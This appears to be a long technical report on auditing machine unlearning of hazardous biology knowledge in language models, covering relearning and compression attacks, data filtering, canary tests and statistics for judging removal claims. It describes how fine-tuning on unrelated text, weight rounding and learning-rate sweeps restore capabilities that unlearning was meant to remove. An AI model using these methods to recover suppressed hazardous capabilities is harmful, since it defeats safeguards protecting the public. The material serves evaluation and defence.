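Some attacks use no information about the forgotten subject. Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned their unlearned models on ordinary web text. The Zephyr model unlearned with RMU then scored 65.7% on WMDP's biology questions, up from 14.6%, compared with 66.3% before unlearning. They trained for 1,000 steps, but in most of their experiments on a related biology dataset, 100 steps were enough for full recovery.

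Even fine-tuning on school mathematics can restore an unlearned capability. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems, raised the biology score of a Llama 3 model unlearned with RMU from 28.1% to 69.5%, while its MMLU score fell by three points. The word problems contain no virology, so the model can't have learned the answers from them.

Compression requires no training. Most people who run open models first reduce each weight to four bits, rounding it to one of 16 values. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) measured how far typical unlearning methods move the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The average change was between 47 and 828 times smaller than the gap between neighbouring values, so most weights round to the same value as before unlearning. A few lie near a rounding boundary and round to a different value, which may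 be why compression only partly restores what was unlearned.

Sadhu and colleagues found that compression raised the biology scores of their unlearned models by about five to seven percentage points. They also cite a 2025 ICLR paper that reported recovery of up to 83%, so the effect evidently varies widely. In their own experiments, the methods that survived compression had mostly removed very little, with an average drop of 1.6 points. They propose concentrating the changes in a small part of the network and making each one large enough to survive rounding. With this method, compression lowered the biology score by a further four points.

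An institute should test both the original model and a version compressed by rounding its weights. A clearly higher score for the compressed version would be strong evidence that the original contains hidden knowledge, because rounding the weights cannot add facts to them.

### Published unlearned models in 2026

In February 2026, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues compared nine earlier methods on Llama 3.1 models with eight billion parameters in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. They counted the training steps each model needed to exceed 60% on WMDP's biology questions, and repeated the attack at five learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights. The table shows results for four of the methods and, for comparison, a Llama 3.1 model with no unlearning.

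| Method | Score before the attack | Steps at the lowest learning rate | Steps at the highest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 20% | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | 26% | 60% not reached in 510 steps | 23 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 28% | 60% not reached in 510 steps | 46 |
| TAR, designed to resist further training | 29% | 60% not reached in 510 steps | 66 |
| No unlearning | 48% | 93 | 10 |

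A tester who tried only the lowest learning rate would have concluded that TAR resisted relearning, because the model scored only 31% after 510 steps. At the highest rate, the same model scored above 60% after 66 steps. None of the nine methods resisted relearning at every learning rate.

The control in the last row, a model without unlearning, also needed some training to reach 60%. So the step counts for the other models include some ordinary improvement on the test as well as recovery.

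Rosati and colleagues also built a defence that blocks relearning without removing anything. It rescales some of the weights and adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's answers, but ordinary training then breaks the model. When they applied it to the ELM model in the table, training broke the model within about ten steps at every learning rate, so the relearning attack failed even though any knowledge hidden in the weights was still there. They also proved that an attacker who understands this kind of defence can undo it by making the model larger, and that the work required grows in proportion to the number of added layers.

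### Models that never saw the hazardous data

The alternative to unlearning is to remove the hazardous documents before training starts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. *Deep Ignorance* reported no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

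The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of papers the filter had removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not raise their scores on hazardous biology, as expected if they had no hidden knowledge to recover. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous text.

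Rosati and colleagues also attacked one of these filtered models, and at their highest learning rate it scored above 60% after about 126 steps. This is consistent with O'Brien and colleagues' results, because they trained even their unfiltered model only until it scored about 50%. The attacked model exceeded that score, so the attack must have taught it new facts or better test-taking.

Filtering has a different weakness, which is that filtered models can still use hazardous information that somebody supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence or combination of defences withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

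Developers already filter training data to some extent. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, reported that filtering at Anthropic cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33% relative to chance while preserving beneficial capabilities. In a model card quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its 2025 open-weights model. In the same article, Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained that the companies reveal very little about how they filter.

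Filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on how thorough the filtering is. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens within documents. With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document removal.

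They then trained the models on medical papers until each matched the unfiltered model. The model with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens as the one unlearned with RMU, but the model with document removal needed only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering leaves in medical passages that appear inside otherwise unrelated documents, which would explain much of the difference. The advantage of filtering over RMU grew with model size.

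Other researchers keep the hazardous data but confine what the model learns from it to a removable part. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering* lets documents labelled as hazardous update only a small reserved set of weights, which the developer sets to zero after training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a separate module for each subject, such as virology or cybersecurity, so a developer can switch subjects on for trusted users and off for everyone else.

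Roland and colleagues measured the remaining virology capability as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to match it. At a ratio of 0.6, the restricted model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Their method's results stayed close to those of data filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. When half of the training data had no labels, their method did better than filtering, with a ratio of 0.60 compared with 0.85, apparently because unlabelled virology text still updated mainly the virology module.

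The researchers tested recovery with only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect recovery to increase with more tokens, even in filtered models. Anthropic, where some of them work, has not applied the method to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its largest systems.

### Telling recovery from fresh learning

The most important control is a model that never had the knowledge, as the failure of one auditing method shows. In a soft-token attack, the tester adds a few artificial tokens to the prompt and adjusts their numerical values until the model produces the text that unlearning was supposed to remove. Researchers had taken a successful attack as evidence that the text was still in the model.

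Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, ran the attack on Llama 2 models with seven billion parameters, using TOFU's fictitious authors. The attack needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to make a model that had learned about these fictitious authors produce the target text. It needed between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had unlearned them and 3.07 for a model that had never trained on them, so it could not distinguish the three kinds of model.

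A single soft token was enough to make a model produce a random string of 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. The 150-character string, drawn from 94 possible characters, contains about 980 bits of information, while one soft token in this model consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers. A tester who already knows the target therefore has ample room to write it into the prompt.

Relearning attacks can go wrong in the same way if the training data contain the answers. Testing on held-out facts, as Deeb and Roger do, prevents that, but the model can still learn how to take the test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. They also trained filtered models on papers they had rewritten to contain false biology, and the models' scores often went up. A tester without a control could have reported the increase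 as recovered knowledge.

The control model should get the same treatment as the unlearned one, including the same data, number of steps and search over learning rates. Deeb and Roger report the best result over six learning rates and six passes through the data, and picking the best of so many results raises the score a little even when the model has retained none of the removed knowledge. If the control goes through the same search, its score will be inflated in the same way.

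Testers should also measure general ability. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised one damaged Llama 3 model's WMDP biology score from 26% to 54%, but its MMLU score also rose from 25% to 55%. The training had repaired the model as a whole, so the higher biology score is weak evidence about virology in particular.

Two unlearned Llama 3 models regained more than half of their lost biology score when a researcher cancelled an activation pattern that unlearning had introduced. But in a small sample of the newly correct answers, the model's written reasoning supported the chosen option in only 40% of cases for one model and 47% for the other. In the rest, the reasoning was incoherent, contradicted the choice or gave no support for it. Even among answers that had been correct throughout, the shares were only 63% and 60%, so unlearning had damaged the models' explanations in general. A recovered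 score therefore overstates how much usable help has returned.

### What a failed attack supports

Suppose the institute trains the developer's model on some virology facts and then tests it with 157 four-option questions about others. The model gets 39 right, or 25%, the rate expected from guessing. With 95% confidence, its true accuracy on such questions after this attack is at most about 31%. After correcting for guessing, that limit means the attack can recover at most about 8% of the answers.

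The confidence level accounts only for chance in the test questions, not for the choice of attack. If A(b) is the highest accuracy that any attack with budget b could reach, each attack the testers try gives a lower bound on A(b), just as a canary audit gives a lower bound on ε. The upper limit of 31% applies only to the attack they ran, with the data, budget and learning rates they used. TAR passed at one learning rate and failed at another, and Rosati and colleagues' defence blocked ordinary training without removing anything.

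Testers can learn more from a failed relearning attack by running the same attack on a model that is known to hide the knowledge. Deeb and Roger made such a model by teaching it random birthdays while allowing only the first half of its layers to change. They then froze those layers and unlearned the birthdays in the second half, so the frozen layers must still have held the information. After unlearning, the model's accuracy on the birthdays was 35%. Retraining it on some of them raised its accuracy on the others to 83%.

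An attack that passes this check can detect at least one kind of hiding. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that it might miss facts if a model hides each one in a different place. Their design also doesn't suit a skill such as programming, because practice on some tasks really does teach a model to do others.

### Cost to recover as a ratio

Step counts and token counts are hard to interpret on their own. The institute could ask the developer to report a ratio instead:

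cost-to-recover ratio = cost of bringing the unlearned model to a target score / cost of bringing a model that never had the knowledge to the same score

Testers should measure both amounts of effort using the best attack they can find. A ratio near zero means that most of the knowledge was only hidden. A ratio near one means that, for the attacks tried, the unlearned model is no easier to teach than a model that starts without the knowledge.

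*Beyond Data Filtering* provides the numbers for such a calculation. The experiment removed biology knowledge from 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, then trained them on biology articles mixed with other text until they predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. The ratios below use the strictly filtered model as the model that never learned biology.

| Model | Biology tokens needed | Ratio |
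|---|---|---|
| Unlearned with RMU | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Trained without biology articles | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Trained without biology, medicine, chemistry or environment articles | 92 million | 1.00 |
| Biology confined to reserved weights, then deleted | 92 million | 1.00 |

The ratio can depend heavily on the comparison model. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the RMU model has a ratio of 0.67 when compared with the document-removal model, but only 0.08 when compared with the token-removal model. A developer could make unlearning look better by choosing a carelessly filtered comparison model, so the report should describe the filter.

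Suppose, using invented numbers, that the institute sets a target of 55% on held-out virology questions and trains each model to that target three times. The filtered model needs 36, 40 and 44 million tokens, and the unlearned model needs 5, 6 and 7 million. The ratio of the averages is 6/40 = 0.15, and the most extreme pairings of runs give 0.11 and 0.19. An attacker would therefore need about 15% as many training tokens to restore the capability in the unlearned model as to teach it to the filtered model.

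Suppose the testers had stopped at 4 million tokens, before the model reached the target. They could report only that the ratio for this attack is above 4/40 = 0.10. They could not call the removal successful, and a better attack might still bring the ratio below that.

A ratio well above one would be suspicious, since a model that has merely lost some knowledge should not be much harder to teach than one that never had it. The developer may have made the model resistant to training, as TAR is designed to do.

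The developer of a very large model will rarely have a filtered copy for comparison. It could measure the ratio on pairs of smaller models and check whether the ratio changes with size, as Rathi and Radford did, but it would then have to extrapolate the value for the full model.

The institute also needs to know the cost in dollars. If teaching the filtered model in the example costs $200, recovering the knowledge from the unlearned one costs about $30. Neither sum would stop a determined attacker. Retraining Maiwald and colleagues' largest filtered protein model cost about $80.

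## What a passed canary test does and does not show

Suppose the developer in the running case offers the institute a canary test. The developer planted noise canaries among the virology documents before training, and later applied unlearning to both together. An auditor then tested the unlearned model and found no trace of the canaries. The developer concludes that the hazardous capability is gone.

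That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The test would have detected any canary traces that remained.
2. Removing the influence of the hazardous documents removes the capability.
3. The developer's procedure treated the canaries and the hazardous documents alike.
4. The hazardous knowledge was no harder to remove than the canaries.
5. The removal lasts when somebody later fine-tunes, compresses or otherwise changes the model.

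The argument fails if any of its five premises is false. Textbooks in the retain set might still teach the model virology, the developer might have taken special care to remove the canaries, facts that appear in many documents might survive when random text that appears only once does not, and a little further training might restore what was removed. If the institute were 90% sure of each premise, and the premises were independent, it could be only 59% sure that all five were true.

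Without premise 1, a passed test is not even good evidence about the canaries.

### Why an audit cannot set an upper limit

An audit gives only a lower bound on ε. It can refute a claim that ε is smaller than that bound. But even when the bound is low, the true ε could be larger, and only a proof can rule that out.

More data can raise the lower bound towards the true value but cannot give an upper bound. Steinke and colleagues describe an ideal case in which the true ε is 4 and the auditor guesses as accurately as that value allows. After 10,000 guesses, she knows that ε is at least 3.87, but her data do not rule out an ε of 40.

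One reason is that a leak can be rare and still make ε unlimited, as with the earlier procedure that publishes its whole dataset 1% of the time. If an unlearning procedure returned the original model unchanged in 1% of runs, an auditor who repeated it 300 times would have a 5% chance of never seeing it fail. With 3,000 repetitions she would probably catch this fault, but she would have the same 5% chance of missing one that occurs in 0.1% of runs.

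Some audits are too weak to detect anything. Sarmasarkar and colleagues compared their method with an older one that estimates true and false positive rates from pairs of models. With ten runs, the older method gives a bound of zero even if the auditor makes no mistakes, so a developer could pass it without having unlearned anything. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' own near-zero result for model clipping may also reflect a weak audit.

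How far a pass should reassure the institute depends on the power of the test. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (*Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2020)) sets out a test for users who want to know whether a company has deleted their data, and treats its power as the user's confidence in the deletion. But the user's confidence should also depend on what she believed beforehand. By Bayes' rule,

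odds of a trace after a pass = odds before the test × (1 − power) / (1 − false alarm rate)

In the earlier example, a faint trace lets an auditor guess each canary correctly 60% of the time. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that this trace remains or that none does. A test with 20 canaries has only a 13% chance of detecting the trace, so a pass lowers the probability that it remains from 50% to 47%. A test with 200 canaries has an 86% chance of detecting it, so a pass lowers that probability from 50% to 13%. If she was initially 90% sure of a trace, perhaps because the developer used a method that often fails, she should still think it 57% likely after the model passes the larger test.

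### A p-value used as a score for forgetting

A widely used measure of unlearning in language models counts the failure to find a difference as success. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, introduced the benchmark of fictitious authors mentioned earlier. A model first learns 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors and must then forget two, ten or twenty of them. The developers of the benchmark also train a reference model without those authors. For each question, they calculate a truth ratio from the probabilities that a model gives to several wrong answers and to a paraphrase of the right one:

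truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) / P(right answer)^(1/length)

The exponents prevent long answers from scoring lower just because they contain more tokens. A model that has learned about an author scores the right answer higher than wrong ones and has a low ratio.

Maini and colleagues compare the ratios of the unlearned model with those of the reference model using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test statistic, D, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. A D of 0.2 means that the share of questions with a ratio below some cut-off differs by 20 percentage points between the models. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. They call this p-value "forget quality" and count a high value as strong forgetting.

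A high p-value can also mean that the test had too few questions. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026) gives an approximation that makes the dependence visible, where n is the number of questions in the forget set:

forget quality ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

The table applies it to the three versions of the benchmark.

| Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality if D = 0.2 | Smallest D that fails at the 0.05 threshold |
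|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The same gap between the models passes easily with 40 questions and fails badly with 200.

Published results show this effect. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* reports a forget quality of 0.77 for two authors, far above the threshold, and 0.0014 for ten, below it. The approximation gives gaps of about 0.15 and 0.19, respectively. If the smaller gap had come from 200 questions, its forget quality would have been about 0.02, and the method would have failed for two authors as well. The method also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model that scored 0.77 still contained everything it had learned about the two authors.

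Maini and colleagues used the measure mainly to show that unlearning had failed, which is a sound use of it. None of their four baseline methods reached 0.05 on the smallest forget set, so even 40 questions were enough to show the failure. They also had a practical reason to test a single pair of models, since a rival proposal required more than 500 model copies. It is a problem to make a score above the threshold the goal, as *DP2Unlearning* (2025) does when it interprets any p-value of 0.05 or more as good forgetting. The score can also depend heavily on which version of the right answer the tester uses, as *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found by comparing the original answers with paraphrases.

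With enough data, a test has the opposite problem and detects even the slight differences between two models trained from scratch on the same retain set with different training settings. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that such a test would reject a model retrained without the forget set, although retraining is a valid way to unlearn. It proposes a test on three samples instead of two, but a rejection is still evidence that unlearning failed, so a developer who wants to pass still benefits from a small sample.

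### Making the developer show that the trace is small

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The tester states a margin, which is the largest trace she would accept. Her null hypothesis is that the true trace is at least that large, and she accepts the developer's claim only if she can reject that hypothesis. For a canary test at the 5% level, she calculates a one-sided 95% upper limit on the trace and checks that it is below the margin. A weak test estimates the trace imprecisely, which leaves the upper limit high and the claim unproven.

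This limit applies to the quantity the tester measured, such as the average reading of a noise test. It does not bound ε, which covers every test anyone could run on the model.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, use equivalence tests, which they believe nobody had applied to such claims about unlearning before. They studied a method that makes an image classifier forget one class by changing only the weights it ranks as most relevant to that class. They tested whether this choice of weights matters by comparing it with a random choice of the same number of weights. To measure what remained of the class, they averaged the classifier's internal features over five images of it and checked how many other images of the class they could recognise by closeness to that average.

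They fixed a margin of five percentage points in advance, slightly above the usual variation between training runs. Since neither version was supposed to be better, they ran two one-sided tests, one for each direction. On CIFAR-10, 93.2% of the images were recognisable with the chosen weights and 93.9% with random ones, and the tests showed that the two versions were equivalent within the margin. Both had forgotten very little, since only 41.5% of the images were recognisable with a retrained model.

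On CIFAR-100, the figures were 25.5% and 26.7%. An ordinary test found no significant difference, which would have counted as a success under the logic of forget quality. But the equivalence test did not succeed, because results varied too much from class to class. Habbati and colleagues estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten. They treat this comparison as unresolved and rely on a less variable measure, which did establish equivalence.

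A forget-quality result can be turned into an equivalence test too. *Nullify* (2026) reports a score of 0.58 with 400 questions and treats this as confirmation that the model is indistinguishable from the reference. By the approximation, that score corresponds to an observed gap of about 0.06. With 400 independent questions, each of the two measured curves lies within 0.074 of its true curve with 97.5% confidence. The true gap is therefore at most about 0.06 + 2 × 0.074, or 0.20, with 95% confidence. This would support a claim that the two are equivalent within a margin of 0.25, but not within 0.1.

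### What 48 canaries can rule out

The Gaussian-noise test suits this approach because its behaviour without a trace is known exactly. A trace raises the average reading, and with the 48 canaries that Shkabrii and colleagues used, that average has a standard error of 1/√48, or 0.144.

Suppose the average after unlearning is exactly zero, which looks like a perfect result. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the true shift is

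0 + 1.645 × 0.144 ≈ 0.24

Shkabrii and colleagues report their results as detectability, which compares the values for planted noise with values for fresh noise that the model never saw. It is 0 if the planted value is higher half of the time and 1 if it is always higher. For a true shift μ,

detectability = 2 · Φ(μ/√2) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 0.24 gives a detectability of about 0.13, which means that a planted value would be the higher one 57% of the time. A zero reading from 48 canaries cannot exclude this.

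Power gives a more demanding figure. An ordinary test at the 5% level reports a trace when the average exceeds 0.24. To exceed that in 80% of tests, the true shift must be

(1.645 + 0.842) × 0.144 ≈ 0.36

The same calculation for larger numbers of canaries gives the following.

| Canaries | Upper limit on the shift after a zero reading | Detectability at that limit | Shift needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
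| 48 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 750 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

To halve the limit, the auditor needs four times as many canaries.

The last column also gives the smallest margin that is fair to an honest developer. If the institute set a margin of 0.24 for 48 canaries, the developer would pass only with an average reading below zero, so a model with no trace at all would fail half of the time. With a margin of 0.36, that model would pass 80% of the time.

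A developer that plans ahead and keeps a complete record of its canaries could test thousands instead of 48 with little extra work, though it would also have to unlearn them. The pretraining run that Shkabrii and colleagues used had noise planted in 51,200 texts, but its creators published the noise for only a random 1% of them. The 48 canaries were the published ones from the last tenth of training, where traces are strongest. Shkabrii and colleagues caution that passing current benchmarks does not prove that the information can never be recovered.

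### No traces in 300 items

Some tests give a yes or no for each item instead of an average. The auditor might show the model the beginning of each planted text, for example, and check whether it completes the text word for word. Suppose she draws 300 texts at random from 10,000 and the model completes none. If it could still complete a share p of all the texts, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives

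p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

So with 95% confidence, at most about 1% of the texts survive, which could still mean 100 texts out of 10,000. Statisticians call this estimate the rule of three because the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of items drawn. If she had drawn only 48, the limit would be about 6%.

The rule assumes that the check catches every surviving text. If it catches only half, the limit doubles to 2%. The rule is almost useless for single noise canaries. In the earlier example with a shift of 0.3, the auditor flagged only about 2% of the canaries with a trace, so even if she flagged none of 300, up to 47% of them could have one.

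The limit also holds only for the population from which she drew the items. A random sample of planted texts or of the developer's forget set doesn't support a claim about virology documents that the developer overlooked. The items must also be independent. The largest forget set in TOFU has 400 questions about only 20 authors. If unlearning tends to succeed or fail for a whole author at a time, a clean result is closer to 20 observations than to 400, and the limit on the share of authors whose information survives is about 14%.

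### Checking that the test can find a trace

The accuracy of a power calculation depends on its assumptions about the trace. Testers can check those assumptions with positive controls, which are cases known to contain a trace, such as the model that Deeb and Roger built to hide birthdays. The simplest positive control for a canary test is the model before unlearning.

Suppose an auditor with 48 noise canaries measures a shift of 0.2 before unlearning and zero afterwards. If 0.2 was the true shift, her test had only a 40% chance of detecting the trace when it was fully present, so the later pass is very weak evidence that the trace was removed. If the first reading had been 0.6, the test would almost certainly have detected the full trace, and the upper limit of 0.24 on the remaining shift would mean that no more than about 40% of the trace was left. With 750 canaries, that maximum would be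 10%. A margin is easier to interpret as a fraction of the original trace than as a shift alone.

A test that detects the full trace may still miss a faint one. To check this, the auditor needs partly unlearned models, which she can get by stopping the unlearning procedure early or running it at reduced strength. Sarmasarkar and colleagues did something similar with a linear regression, reducing the protective noise in steps and trying a version of the guessing method they had used on model clipping. The method's bound was 0.03 when the proven ε was 1, 0.45 when it was 5, and 2.7 when it was 20. The method therefore responds to growing leakage in that setting, where the auditor could inspect the weights directly. The experiment does not show whether it would respond as well with a neural network.

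Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, used controls to test measures of unlearning. They trained 30 models on the facts in a TOFU forget set, presented in various ways, and 30 on similar data without those facts. A good measure should score every model in the first group above every model in the second. ROUGE, a common measure of word overlap between a model's answer and the correct one, scored a model from the first group above one from the second only 79% of the time, so anyone relying on it would often mistake a model that knew the facts for one that did not.

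*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) used the same design for 20 measures and added 150 unlearned models, which it compressed or briefly retrained. It notes that compression can lower a ROUGE score by making a model write worse, regardless of what the model knows. Unlearning can damage a model in the same way, so a test might find nothing because the model no longer works properly.

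The institute could guard against this by asking the developer to leave a random tenth of the canaries out of the forget set. If the auditor still finds traces of those canaries and none of the others, the test evidently still works on the unlearned model. If she finds traces of neither group, she cannot tell from the canaries alone whether the unlearning procedure removed more than intended or disrupted the gradients her test relies on.

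### Correcting for many tests

An institute that takes premise 1 seriously will run several tests, with different canaries and different ways of scoring them. If it runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and fails the developer whenever any test finds a trace, a clean model will fail 64% of the time. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the 5% among the tests, so that each uses a 0.25% level. But the stricter threshold makes real traces harder to find. For the test with 48 canaries, the shift needed for 80% power rises from 0.36 to 0.53.

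*When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* (2026) reports how much statistical power its test loses when corrected for multiple comparisons. The paper tests predicted upper limits on the probability that fine-tuning makes a model forget a given fact, using 32 training runs and 64 facts. With the correction, a fact with a predicted limit of 5% counts as a violation only if the model forgets it in at least eight runs, and the test reaches 80% power only if the true probability of forgetting is above 30%. Without the correction, five runs would be enough, and the test would have the same power at a true probability of about 20%. The paper concludes that passing the test rules out only large violations.

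If the developer claims that all 20 traces are below their margins, the institute can require all 20 equivalence tests to succeed at the ordinary 5% level. The claim is false if even one trace exceeds its margin, and that trace has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. A correction for multiple testing is necessary only if the developer may base its claim on only the tests that succeeded.

*K-Bench* (2026) shows how evaluators can limit such choices. It fixes all its statistical tests before collecting results and corrects for multiple comparisons separately in tests of forgetting and tests of collateral damage. It also reports more than 95% power to detect a 30% relative reduction with 600 paired observations. But its tests compare a model with and without unlearning, so a significant result shows that the method had an effect, not how much the model still retains.

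Choosing among versions of a model creates the same problem as choosing among tests. Shkabrii and colleagues measured each run on the noise canaries every 25 training steps to map the trade-off between forgetting and usefulness. A developer who published only the version with the best result would be selecting partly for luck. Suppose 20 versions all have a true shift of 0.2 and the developer tests each with 48 canaries. Each version has an 8% chance of a reading at or below zero. If the readings were independent, there would be an 82% chance of at least one such reading. The developer should therefore choose the version using one set of canaries and let the auditor test it once, on a set not used in that choice.

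## Removing data's influence is not removing a capability

Even if the canary test was powerful and the developer has removed the influence of every document in the forget set, the model can still be dangerous. Premise 2 says that removing this influence must also remove the hazardous capability, and some researchers build on a similar assumption. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys unlearning as a security measure and names "true forgetting", defined as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set, as the minimum meaningful defence against hazardous knowledge. A model can also be harmless without meeting that standard.

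### Two different claims

Claiming that data was removed means claiming that nobody can tell the unlearned model from one made without the forget set, beyond the differences that ε and δ allow. This does not limit what either model can do.

A claim of capability removal is absolute. It names a harmful task, a class of methods for getting the model to perform it (such as prompts, tools or further training), a budget b and a success rate r. It then states that

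highest success rate of any method in the class that costs at most b ≤ r

The institute might require, for example, that nobody spending less than $10,000 can get the model to complete any of 50 virology tasks in more than 2% of attempts. The claim should also say who is using the model because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, whether a model enables somebody to make a toxic molecule depends partly on what that person already knows.

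| | Data removal | Capability removal |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer specifies | A list of documents | A task, methods, a budget and a maximum success rate |
| What testers compare the model with | A model made without those documents | The maximum success rate |
| Would a model retrained without the documents pass? | Yes, by definition | Only if the remaining data don't support the task |
| Does the source of the knowledge matter? | Yes | No |

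Two papers from 2026 propose separate names for the two goals. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve "machine unlearning" for data removal. They classify WMDP as a test of capability suppression because its goal isn't to delete a defined part of the training data. They also note that removing a capability requires a policy decision, such as whether forgetting how to make bombs covers only step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry.

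Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call removing the forget set's influence "untraining". They reserve "unlearning" for removing a behaviour or concept that the forget set only illustrates, and they judge it against a model trained without any example of that behaviour, including examples the developer missed. This standard is stricter than the one for untraining, but it is still a comparison with another model, and that model might have worked out the behaviour from other data. They conclude that membership inference is the wrong test for a dangerous behaviour, because it may find no trace of the forget set in a model that learned the same thing from other documents. The objection also applies to canary tests, which are a form of membership inference.

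### Perfect deletion with the capability intact

The influence of training data can be removed exactly. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, trained existing language models further and recorded the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates. To delete some examples, the system restored a checkpoint saved before the first of them and replayed the rest of the training with blanks in their place. In one test, it deleted a random 5% of the examples from a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. All 2,775,208,960 parameters matched, bit for bit, those from a separate run in which the deleted examples had contributed nothing.

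No test could find a trace of the deleted examples from that round of training. But the model still has whatever it learned from the other 95%, and from its original pretraining. Abdullah X treats removing the data's influence and removing a capability as separate questions, and draws no conclusion about the model's behaviour from the exact match. The method is also of limited practical use to our developer, because it works only if the developer kept the necessary records from the start, and deleting documents scattered through the training data means replaying nearly all of it.

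A model can acquire a skill without the obvious training data. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excluded unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues report that it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the data included people's own photographs of the character from places such as Disney World. If the developers had also trained it on the cartoons and then perfectly removed their influence, but kept the photographs, the model would have had the same ability.

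A certificate can even show that the capability almost certainly survives. Suppose the retain set includes good virology textbooks, so that 99% of retraining runs without the forget set would produce a model that can do the hazardous task. Suppose also that the developer has proved that its unlearned model is within ε = 0.1 of retraining, with δ = 0. The inequality applies to every set of models, including the set of models that cannot do the task. The probability that unlearning produces one of those is therefore at most e^0.1 × 1%, or about 1.1%, so the capability survives at least 98.9% of the time.

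When the retain set teaches the hazardous task, the developer can remove the capability only by giving up the certificate that the data's influence was removed. Reducing the chance of a capable model from 99% to 1% requires an ε of at least ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6.

### A trace without the capability

A model can also lack a capability while still showing the influence of data that was supposedly removed. Imagine a small model trained only on cookery books, some of them with planted noise. If an auditor could easily detect the noise, the claim that its influence was gone would be false, yet the model would have no virology capability. The image classifier that could no longer recognise the classes it was meant to forget, but kept traces of the pictures, is a real example. A failed canary test therefore refutes the developer's claim about the data, but it is not by itself evidence of danger,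 and the institute still has to test the capability separately.

### What differential privacy lets through

The researchers who devised these guarantees never meant them to prevent people from learning general facts, such as the link between smoking and cancer in the earlier example. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) is a standard textbook that uses the same example. Dwork and Roth want such a study to reach the same conclusion whether or not any one person takes part.

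Hazardous knowledge is usually of this general kind. Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 virology papers in a collection report that a certain laboratory technique works. A program publishes the number of favourable papers with differential privacy at ε = 0.1, using the standard method of adding random noise, here with a standard deviation of about 14. Readers see a figure close to 9,000 and learn that the technique works, but the figure shifts the odds that any particular paper was in the collection by a factor of at most 1.11. An auditor who planted canaries among the papers would find almost no trace of them, even though the program publishes the fact that the institute wanted to keep out of circulation.

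Triantafillou and colleagues observe that deleting a single example from a language model trained with strong differential privacy requires no change to the model, while removing a behaviour would require a substantial one. A developer of such a model could therefore pass a test for individual canaries without unlearning anything.

### Ten thousand documents at once

The developer could extend the guarantee from one document to all of them, but ε would then grow in proportion to the number of documents, as the table shows for δ = 0.

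| Documents in the group | ε for the group | Largest factor on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 10 | 22,026 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 10⁴³ |
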